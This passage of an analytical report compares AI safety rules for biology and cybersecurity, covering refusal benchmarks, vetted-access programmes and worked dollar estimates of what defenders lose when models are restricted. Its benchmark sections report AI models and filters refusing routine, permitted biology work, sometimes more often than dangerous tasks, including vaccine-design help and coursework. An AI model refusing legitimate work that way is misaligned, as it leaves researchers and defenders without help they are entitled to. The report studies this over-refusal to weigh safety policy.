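The researchers, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, believe that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge belongs in the top set. The number of questions in each set reflects what they wanted to test, not how often real biologists ask such things. But if they are right about the fraction, a precise rule could leave most biodefence unaffected. Version B for cybersecurity would be much less selective, because the most ordinary defensive request, searching one's own code for flaws, is also one an attacker would make.

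### How many defenders there are

Every organisation that runs its own software has something to defend. Large technology companies handle part of their customers' defence, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that those customers often have enough homegrown software to need defences of their own. For example, Apple and Google will not look for the missing check on the online shop's website.

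Biodefence is more concentrated than cyberdefence. Few institutions have the specialised laboratories, factories and capacity for clinical trials needed to develop a vaccine. Everyone else benefits from the finished product, and nurses don't need a model's help to redesign it for each patient.

Outbreak detection is the main exception, because it depends on clinics, hospitals and health offices worldwide. Most of their staff need help reading test results and spotting unusual patterns. Fable 5 has been able to interpret lab results and support clinicians since Anthropic's August update, so the current biology rule probably hinders them much less than it does vaccine developers.

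Biology has fewer defenders than cybersecurity, which makes vetting them easier. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking an organisation takes five hours. An AI company could check 2,000 biodefence organisations in 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. Checking a million small businesses that defend their own software would take one person about 2,500 years. Biologists who handle dangerous material also usually answer to a biosafety officer, and the company can ask for proof of that. A security researcher may need only a laptop, so there may be no similar oversight for the company to check.

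But the loss can still be large when there are few defenders, since one vaccine developer may protect millions of people. A small group can also be overlooked. Before OpenAI launched its biodefence programme, Moulange complained that many colleagues working on pandemic preparedness had no special access from any major AI company. Some academics had lacked even paid subscriptions and had gone months without the models that reason through a problem before answering.

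### How often they need help

Some biodefenders, like security teams, work every day. A DNA manufacturer has to screen each order before shipping it, and a health agency has to watch for outbreaks between emergencies. A vaccine project, by contrast, can last years, so a two-week wait for vetted access matters little unless an outbreak has already begun.

AI agents may make more of biology routine. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a language model runs dozens of protein-design tools in sequence. In one automated laboratory, GPT-5 directed tests of more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds, while people only prepared the chemicals and handled the supplies. This work cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by 40%.

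A single refusal can stop such a system. If a model had an independent 2% chance of refusing at each of 20 steps, about a third of runs would fail. In practice, refusals probably cluster by topic, so they might stop every run of a project on a toxin and none on a harmless enzyme. Work done with these systems makes biology's demand more like cybersecurity's, but most of it is general research rather than biodefence.

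### How quickly a fix spreads

The two fields differ most in what happens after someone finds a solution. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers and found that software flaws are an unusually good case for openness. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Some viruses, by contrast, are very hard to vaccinate against, such as HIV, for which decades of research have not produced a vaccine.

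SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that a model can find a flaw and write an exploit entirely within digital systems, while harm in biology requires materials, equipment and laboratory work. Defence differs in the same way, since a model can find a software flaw, write the patch and test it, but if it proposes a vaccine, people still have to make it, test it in the laboratory and in trials, and produce a dose for every patient.

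AI help with design therefore saves a smaller share of the total time for a vaccine than for a software fix. Suppose a software fix takes ten days to write and five to test and distribute. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the whole job takes six days instead of 15, a saving of 60%. Suppose a vaccine takes 12 months to design and 48 to test and manufacture. If AI cuts the design to two months, the vaccine arrives after 50 months instead of 60, a saving of 17%. Blocking that help would slow the software maker much more than the vaccine maker.

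Saving a little time can still matter a great deal during an outbreak. If infections double every ten days, a vaccine that is ready ten days earlier arrives when half as many people have caught the disease. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has a programme called the 100 Days Mission to speed up vaccines against epidemic threats. Losing a week of design work would be serious on a timetable that short.

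The claim about copying is also only partly true of cybersecurity. Anyone can copy a patch for free, but many customers install it late or never. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers hold significant advantages in critical infrastructure as well as in biology. Some biodefence also spreads as easily as a patch, since a DNA manufacturer can install better screening software like any other program.

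*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, which identified four advantages for attackers in biology:

- Pathogens spread by themselves, while vaccines take time to develop and distribute.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defending against it costs billions.
- Attackers can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
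- Attackers can fail and try again, while one defensive failure could be catastrophic.

In biology, defenders have one advantage, which is better access to money, laboratories and knowledge. Attackers in both fields can pick their target and keep trying, but the fields differ in the cost and speed of distributing a defence.

### When both sides get stronger tools

The balance between attackers and defenders can change even if AI helps both equally. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws and finds that when both sides invest more, attackers gain at first, but defenders gain once investment is high enough.

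Suppose a program contains 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search independently and find the same share of them, and defenders immediately fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that defenders missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Found by attackers and missed by defenders |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

When attackers and defenders each find 10% of the flaws, better tools mostly help attackers, because defenders still miss nearly everything attackers find. Once both sides find more than 50%, further improvement starts to favour defenders. If a strict rule held defenders at 50% while attackers with unrestricted models reached 90%, attackers would have 45 usable flaws out of 100, instead of the nine they would have if defenders also reached 90%. The example assumes that the supply of flaws is limited and that users install every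 fix. If Rescorla was right that the supply is practically endless, defenders might never reach the point where better tools favour them.

Biology has no obvious turning point of this kind. An attacker might engineer a new threat, so defenders can't work through a finite list, and identifying a dangerous pathogen doesn't provide a treatment. Clean air and good masks could protect people against almost any airborne disease. A model can help develop these defenses without information on how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a precise biology rule need not slow that work.

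Any such conclusion applies to a particular kind of attack, because a measure that protects against one enemy can make another more dangerous. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* gives the example of a country that has contagious weapons but doesn't use them for fear of infecting its own people. If its neighbour seals the border, the disease is less likely to come back, so attacking becomes safer.

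### What today's biology safeguards block

The best evidence about professional work is *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented "red-team" tasks that hid a biological danger. It gave each task three times to 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the dangerous ones, and most refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones.

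Two of the tasks show how this can happen. One was a routine request for small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, which resembles the first stage of developing an antivenom. The other was a red-team request for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached file revealed that the protein was toxic. The word "toxin" could trigger a filter on the first request, but the text of the second gave no sign of danger.

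Most of the refusals came from filters outside the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Combinations that refused more of the routine tasks also refused more of the dangerous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Companies could probably recover some of the lost work by inspecting the biological data as well as the wording. When asked to judge whether a task was safe, some agents caught a few dangers they had otherwise missed, but this result is preliminary because the filters blocked so many runs.

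The researchers chose routine tasks with some dual-use character, not a random sample of biology, and they do not claim that an ideal model would accept all of the tasks. Many of the researchers work for American Wetware and LatchBio, companies that would probably benefit from fewer refusals. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes daily "frustration" when using leading models for bioengineering.

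Marshall and colleagues found far fewer unnecessary refusals. They tested 52 models with the BioTIER questions, and most answered over 98% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%, and also refused the largest share (96.4%) of the questions that models should not answer for the general public. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that only a minority of models open to the public have a problem with refusing legitimate science.

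The two results are compatible because BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, while BioSecBench's routine tasks are professional research work with data attached. So a student would rarely notice the safeguards on most models, but a working biologist might run into them every day, much as security professionals would under version B.

BioTIER also suggests that stricter safeguards need not block more harmless work. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to the harmless ones barely changed. The over-cautious Claude models mostly refused harmless questions close to dangerous topics, so distinguishing the two more accurately could help them too.

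Weidener and colleagues measured how well models tell the two kinds of request apart. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts that asked for the same kind of work on a harmless, a borderline and a high-risk target. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Each model's score was the share of high-risk prompts it refused minus the share of harmless prompts it refused, so a model that refused 95% of both would score zero. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and refused no more of the high-risk prompts, so it must have refused more harmless ones.

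Such tests can give different results for the same model. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of the RefusalBench prompts but fewer than 30% of the risky BioTIER questions. The prompts differed, and the services that hosted the model may have used different filters. A biologist choosing a substitute would have to test it on the actual job.

After Lassa fever resurged in Nigeria, the government asked scientists to develop vaccines. One Nigerian researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help with the early, computer-based stage of vaccine design. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their answers, but DeepSeek helped, and the laboratory is now ready to test the result.

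In terms of the forgone-benefit formula, the laboratory recovered much of the blocked help from another model. Other biologists could probably do the same, since DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95% of the BioTIER questions that models should refuse. But BioTIER measures only whether a model answers, and nobody yet knows whether the Nigerian design works. A researcher who has to rely on a weaker model may spend months testing a poor candidate. Attackers can use the same substitute, which reduces what the stricter companies gain from refusing.

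### Access for biodefenders

OpenAI has started to serve this demand. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces a programme, launched in May 2026, that pays for selected developers to build biodefence tools with GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's biology model. One of these developers, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens DNA orders by what a sequence would do, which could catch new designs that match no known pathogen.

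OpenAI also extended access to public institutions and their partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI can help it choose promising treatments for new threats. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen altered enzymes for medical use, and CEPI is using it to work on vaccines, including for the current Ebola outbreak. OpenAI's approved uses do not include dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful.

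The programme shows that biodefenders want stronger models and that a company can identify at least some of them. It is weaker evidence of how many there are, because OpenAI chose the handful of organisations it named at launch and the programme accepts applications from around the world. The early participants are also the easiest to vet, since a national laboratory can prove its identity and purpose far more easily than a small university team responding to a local outbreak.

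In a report published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello propose a way to include such teams. Their framework sorts specialised AI tools trained on biological data into four levels of risk. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level, but users of riskier tools would have to show they were legitimate. Developers could ask for less proof if they kept a tool on their own servers, where they can monitor its use and withdraw access. The framework also requires criteria that researchers in varied circumstances can meet.

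Biologists already accept similar checks. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, asks users to register with an institutional email address and agree to its terms. A small laboratory could meet those requirements much more easily than OpenAI's conditions for its mainline models.

Other proposals would restrict more than chatbots. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report with nine measures, including controls on biological tools and datasets that now contribute to medical advances. RAND also proposes making weapon materials harder to obtain. This could reduce reliance on AI safeguards, because an attacker with a model's advice would still need the materials. Cybersecurity has no equivalent control, since exploits require no physical materials.

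### If medicine counts as well

The strongest objection is that cyberdefence should be compared with medicine as a whole, not just biodefence, because patients die when a drug arrives late whether or not it counts as defence. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine, yet in August it was still blocking professional drug development on Fable 5. If AI brought forward by six months a drug that saves 20,000 lives a year, it would save 10,000 lives, which few software patches could match.

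In June 2026, an anonymous biologist argued in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that leading models could save millions of lives and that Anthropic's rules put this at risk. The biologist complained that Fable 5 blocked even undergraduate coursework and questions about personal health. Anthropic's August update addressed much of that complaint, but not the blocks on research.

The biologist also doubted Anthropic's evidence of danger, because outsiders cannot inspect its tests for biological risk. A public Anthropic benchmark of biological data analysis contained apparent mistakes, such as a question about a human organ that used mouse gene data. This evidence is indirect, since that benchmark doesn't test weapons risk and the biologist had not seen the tests that do. If those tests were made as carelessly, Anthropic may be blocking valuable research while adding little protection,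 but the tests could also be sound.

The same essay contains the best reply to its own estimate of what is at stake. It argues that drug development is slow because scientists have to experiment on living things, and that no amount of intelligence is enough to find the perfect drug among some 10<sup>60</sup> possible molecules by reasoning alone. If so, withholding the strongest model delays medicine less than the number of sick people suggests. This does not refute the objection, because even a small delay to a very large benefit does considerable harm.

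Drug companies can also recover more of the lost help than most software defenders can. They are good candidates for vetted access because they are established organisations with legal departments and security staff. Opus 5.5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5.2 at designing binding proteins, though its safeguards may still block a biologist with ordinary access.

The invented figures below show how the comparison can change with the definition. They use the same formula as before, with the value of AI help to cyber defence set at 100.

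| What counts | Value of AI help | Share blocked | Share not recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 100 | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Biodefence only | 20 | 50% | 20% | 2 |
| All biology and medicine | 1,000 | 30% | 10% | 30 |

With these figures, cyber defenders lose over 12 times as much as biodefenders, but biology as a whole loses more than cyber defence. The last row depends heavily on vetting. If drug companies and universities still lost 20% of the blocked value after vetting, rather than 10%, biology's loss would double to 60.

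Cybersecurity probably has a larger defensive demand than biology. It has more defenders, they are harder to vet, and AI can do more of their work from start to finish. Biology may well lose more overall if medicine is counted too. A large loss in medicine would be a reason to loosen the biology rule or vet more biologists, but it would not reduce what software defenders would lose under the same rule.

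## Estimating the size of the forgone benefit

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what defenders would lose under a biology-level rule for cybersecurity. Public figures allow a rough calculation of one part of the loss. If version B had prevented a search of open-source code as large as Anthropic's, software users would have suffered very roughly $140 million in extra damage. Changing one uncertain input can move that estimate as low as $6 million or as high as $900 million.

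### What published estimates measure

*The Great Refactor* (2025), by the American think tank IFP, comes closest to estimating the dollar value of AI-assisted defence. IFP proposes using AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, and expects this to save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities and that each exploited one costs $4.8 million on average, so fixing a vulnerability, at an assumed cost of $3,000, prevents $24,000 of expected damage. But the $2 billion is the value of the whole project, and a weaker model might translate much of the code just as well.

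*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a company that gives defenders a new AI model before everyone else. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks. Compared with giving both sides the model at once, this made attacks about a fifth less frequent and raised defenders' welfare by 3.48 units. One unit is the damage an attacker does in a week with a flaw that nobody has patched, and the paper gives it no dollar value. Defenders have the new model from the start in both cases, so the whole gain comes from delaying attackers' access. The 3.48 units therefore don't measure the forgone benefit, which is what defenders lose when they cannot use the model themselves.

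Other work covers only part of the problem. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates the damage from attacks, which could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year if AI let many more people write the most powerful exploits. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes Irregular's five scales in more detail. It rates the defensive benefit of each request but does not estimate that benefit in dollars.

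### A worked example for open-source flaws

The best public data come from Anthropic's scan of open-source projects. Anthropic could keep running such scans under any version of the rule, so in this example the scan stands in for similar searches by users the rule would block.

By May 2026, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws high or critical. At the confirmed rate of 62.4%, about 3,870 of them would be serious. If defenders had to use a weaker model that finds only a tenth of those serious flaws, they would miss about 3,480.

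Most of those flaws would still have been unpatched in May even if the stronger model had found them. Maintainers had by then fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%. At that rate, missing 3,480 flaws would have deprived users of only about 490 fixes so far.

The number of patched findings grows as maintainers work through the backlog. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 629, about 40% of the number of findings reported by May, though some of the patches were for findings reported later. The table also includes a hypothetical long-run patch rate of 80%.

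| Share of serious flaws the weaker model finds | Flaws missed | Fixes lost at 14% | Fixes lost at 40% | Fixes lost at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,480 | 490 | 1,390 | 2,790 |
| 50% | 1,935 | 270 | 770 | 1,550 |
| 90% | 390 | 55 | 155 | 310 |

The figure of a tenth comes from counts of vulnerabilities found in Firefox. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Mythos Preview later found 271, 180 of them high-severity. Opus 4.6 therefore found about 8% as many, both in total and among high-severity vulnerabilities.

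That ratio may not carry over to other software. For the later search, Mozilla used a system that generated tests, ran many searches in parallel and removed duplicates, so some of the improvement may have come from that system. Firefox is also heavily tested, so most of its remaining flaws are hard to find. A neglected library probably contains more flaws that a weaker model can find. And today's fallback models are much stronger than Opus 4.6. Half is therefore a more reasonable middle value than a tenth, and combined with a 40% fix rate it gives a loss of 770 fixes.

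### From lost fixes to damage

An unfixed flaw does harm only if somebody exploits it. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, checked 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI help and knew of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities across all software was 1.4% of the number newly published, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. VulnCheck (2026) gave a figure of 1% for 2025.

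These rates describe published flaws, which are easier to exploit because attackers can read about them. An attacker has to find an unreported flaw before using it. In Garrity's data, about 23% of the exploited vulnerabilities came under attack on or before the day of publication. Multiplying that by 1.4% gives 0.3%, a sensible low estimate of the rate for flaws that defenders miss. The true rate could be higher than 1.3%, because evidence of an attack can take months or years to appear and serious flaws probably attract more attackers than minor ones.

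The loss per incident is even less certain. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), an analysis of reported security incidents, found a median loss of $603,000 between 2015 and 2024. A few enormous losses raised the mean to $14 million. Both figures mainly cover direct losses, such as response costs and lost revenue.

One exploited flaw can also hurt many organisations, as in the PaperCut attacks. A loss of $14 million per exploited flaw equals the loss from one average incident or about 23 typical ones. The high value is $90 million, the median loss in Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* for extreme incidents that affect several organisations. This equals the loss from about 150 typical incidents.

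The middle values give this estimate:

770 lost fixes × 1.3% exploited × $14 million = about $140 million

This estimate is the damage from missing one large batch of flaws, not an annual figure. The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their middle values.

| Input | Value for a small loss | Middle value | Value for a large loss | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws the weaker model finds | 90% | 50% | 10% | $28 million to $250 million |
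| Share of found flaws that maintainers fix | 14% | 40% | 80% | $50 million to $280 million |
| Share of flaws that attackers exploit | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% | $32 million to $290 million |
| Loss per exploited flaw | $0.6 million | $14 million | $90 million | $6 million to $900 million |

The estimate is most sensitive to the loss per exploited flaw, whose high value is 150 times its low value. None of the other inputs changes the result by more than a factor of about nine. The total ranges from about $100,000 with every input at its low value to almost $7 billion with every input at its high value.

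Neither extreme is likely. The high extreme implies that attackers would exploit 75 of the missed flaws, at a cost of about $90 million each. Google counted only 90 previously unknown flaws exploited worldwide in 2025, according to Pesoli and colleagues. By comparison with the $90 million figure, the WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted a third of hospital trusts for a week and cost £92 million, according to *The fiscal risks posed by cyberattacks*, a paper from the OBR, Britain's fiscal watchdog.

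The middle estimate may still be too high. At IFP's value of $24,000 per flaw, the 770 lost fixes would be worth about $18 million. Attackers who can't use one flaw may also get in another way, for instance with a stolen password. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that only 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. If half the attackers would have found another way in, fixing the flaws would have prevented $70 million of damage.

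However, the example covers only one scan of open-source code. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, reports that its own system found 14,090 new vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. The example also leaves out the flaws that companies find in their own software. The total for all defenders could be several times larger, though different scans may have found some of the same flaws.

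### Why average breach costs mislead

The best-known figures for the cost of a breach come from IBM, which sells security products and services. Baker Donelson's *Ten Key Insights from IBM's Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives IBM's averages as $4.44 million worldwide and $10.22 million in the United States. Multiplying either average by the number of exploited flaws would produce an estimate that depends heavily on which breaches IBM included.

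Insurance claims show that the cost of an incident depends heavily on company size. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), the average incident cost $325,000 at companies with less than $2 billion in revenue and $11.9 million at larger ones. The average across both groups, weighted by number of claims, is about $600,000. Only 0.7% of claims from the smaller companies reached $5 million, so IBM's worldwide average is close to a worst case for them. Large companies made 2% of the claims but accounted for more than half of the costs, according to Carrier Management (2025).

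The average cost also depends on what counts as an incident. techUK's *Government publishes independent study revealing cost of cyber attacks to UK economy* (2025) gives an average of about £195,000 for a "significant" attack on a British business, but the study counted any successful attack that cost at least £500, and including so many small attacks lowers the average. The British figure isn't an independent check on Cyentia's either, because the government report behind it, DSIT's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks*, bases its averages on Cyentia's data.

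Some estimates start from the cost per stolen record. The Ponemon Institute, which does the research for IBM's report, interviews companies and divides their total losses by the number of records, according to ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach*. But Cyentia Institute has found that losses don't rise in proportion to the records stolen. *A Review of the Economic Costs of Cyber Incidents* (2024) found a "vast variety of unfounded estimates" in the field.

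An average over all breaches also includes many that no patch would have stopped, such as those that began with a phishing email. Valuing a fix properly would require data on losses from attacks that used software flaws, including the losses of every victim of each flaw. No public source seems to provide this data.

### Hours saved and prices paid

Another measure of the loss is the labour needed to replace the blocked model. If a specialist needs 40 hours to find a serious flaw and charges $150 an hour, finding the 1,935 flaws missed in the middle case would take about 77,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work, and cost $11.6 million.

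AI also creates some work. To calculate the cost of a confirmed finding, Pesoli and colleagues divide the total cost of producing and checking all the candidates by the number that turn out to be real. Checking the 6,202 candidates for four hours each at the same rate would cost $3.7 million, or about $960 per confirmed serious flaw. Subtracting this leaves a saving of nearly $10 million on the 1,935 flaws, before the cost of running the model.

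This figure is much lower than $140 million because it measures the cost of the search rather than the damage a flaw could do. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* makes the same criticism of labour savings in general. The figure also assumes someone would pay for every search, but volunteer projects rarely could.

What companies already spend on such work provides another comparison:

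- Google paid outside researchers more than $17 million for vulnerability reports in 2025, according to Pesoli and colleagues.
- Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to Project Glasswing, according to the site stateofai.pages.dev.
- IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat committed $5 billion to finding and patching open-source flaws with AI and more than 20,000 engineers, as described in Heather Meeker's *IBM’s $5 Billion Bet on Open Source Security* (2026).

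These sums show that some companies value the work at far more than $10 million, but they don't measure its benefit. Usage credits probably cost Anthropic less than their list price, and IBM's commitment pays for a lot of human labour that a rule on AI would not block. The cost of the whole job is also unclear. *Patching All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software* put it at about $1.9 billion, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion.

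Bounties probably understate the value of a fix. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), points out that whoever finds a flaw may earn less than the fix is worth to everyone who uses the same code. It also notes that most bounty programmes are reducing their payments now that AI can find flaws. A flaw doesn't become less dangerous because more people can find it, so a falling bounty doesn't show that a fix prevents less damage.

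Prices on the market for attack tools have the opposite problem. In 2024, one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. AISLE, which sells a vulnerability scanner, argues that such prices are a conservative measure of expected losses, because a buyer expects to gain more than the price. That may be true of the few flaws a broker would want, but the broker is paying for a reliable, exclusive and often complicated attack on a well-protected device. At $5 million each, the 1,935 missed flaws would be worth almost $10 billion, although most of them could never be turned into an attack a broker would buy.

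### A rough figure for analysing attacks

The value of AI help with incident response can be compared with what companies pay outside specialists. The smaller companies in NetDiligence's data spent an average of $152,000 per incident on crisis services. If AI could save a fifth of that, the benefit would be about $30,000 per incident.

The share of the work that version B would block is unknown. Campbell and colleagues found that older models refused 12.2% of student defenders' requests. With that figure as a placeholder, the company would lose about $1,900 per incident if it recovered half of the blocked help by other means. If version B blocked half of the work and the company recovered only a quarter of the blocked help, the loss would be about $11,400. For 10,000 such incidents a year, the loss would total between $19 million and $114 million.

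The number of incidents is also hard to estimate. DSIT's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* puts the yearly cost of significant attacks at £14.7 billion. At £195,000 each, that implies about 75,000 attacks a year in Britain alone, but many of them were too small to need $152,000 of outside help.

Delay could cost more than the extra labour. Suppose refusals slowed the response in one incident out of ten, and the attacker used the extra time to increase a $325,000 loss by a tenth. That would add an average of $3,250 per incident, more than the $1,900 of lost labour savings. There are no public data on how often this happens.

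### Why training is so hard to price

A student who can't get an answer from a model today may lose an hour, but the value of that hour depends on what happens years later. Estimating it would require knowing how much more students learn with AI, how many of them go on to work in security, and how many attacks each additional specialist prevents. Nobody has measured how much more students learn with current models in a security course, and the effect of one more specialist on the number of attacks may be impossible to isolate.

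Tutors' fees are a poor proxy for the value of a model's help, because most students who ask for it would not have hired a tutor. Reporting the lost training in hours, or in exercises not completed, is therefore more honest than adding a dollar figure to the total.

### How the loss differs between versions

The middle case for open-source flaws can be extended to all three versions. Version A would also send requests for help with patches to a weaker model. The table is based on the assumptions that this would prevent a quarter of the fixes for flaws defenders still found, and that vetted defenders would lose nothing under version C.

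| Version | Share of the work, by value, that vetted defenders do | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | $175 million |
| B | None | $140 million |
| C, narrow vetting | 50% | $70 million |
| C, wide vetting | 90% | $14 million |

If every company applied version A to all its models and defenders had no other substitute, they would miss all 3,870 flaws, a loss of about $280 million.

Version C has the widest range because the result depends on who gets access. Lawfare contrasts Anthropic's early approach, which limited access to a small group, with OpenAI's preference for wider, tiered access. A small group can do much of the most valuable work if its members maintain widely used software. Glasswing's roughly 50 partners reported more serious flaws in their first month than Anthropic's scan flagged in over 1,000 open-source projects. But such a group does little for a small company's private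 code, which only that company can search.

### How the loss changes over time

The loss from any version of the restrictions should shrink as defenders get access to other strong models. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says that, by most assessments, China will match the leading American models' cyber abilities in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, so defenders could benefit too.

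*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this process with a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute. In its illustrative baseline, defenders wait 1.43 years on average and sophisticated attackers 1.05 years. About half of the defenders would have a substitute after one year and three quarters after two. Some losses would last longer than others, because a model that finds flaws well may still be poor at reconstructing a break-in.

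The supply of old flaws may also shrink. Suppose defenders ran a similar search every year, each search had 30% fewer flaws left to find than the one before, and the share of the lost help they could not recover halved each year. The loss from version B would then fall from $140 million in the first year to $49 million in the second and $17 million in the third.

Attackers would also get better models, which would make each remaining flaw more dangerous. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that running a complete attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview but as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest models. If falling costs doubled the share of flaws that attackers exploit, the second year's loss would be $98 million instead of $49 million.

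There is little sign yet that the supply of flaws to find is running out. The number of critical vulnerabilities published each day rose from about seven in 2018–21 to ten in 2022–25, and to almost 20 in the weeks after 1 April 2026. Part of that increase comes from a larger software industry and more people looking for flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the number of fixes will stay high or fall as defenders remove the old flaws. If programmers keep adding new flaws, or each new model finds kinds of flaw that earlier models missed, the loss could stay near its first-year level for much longer.
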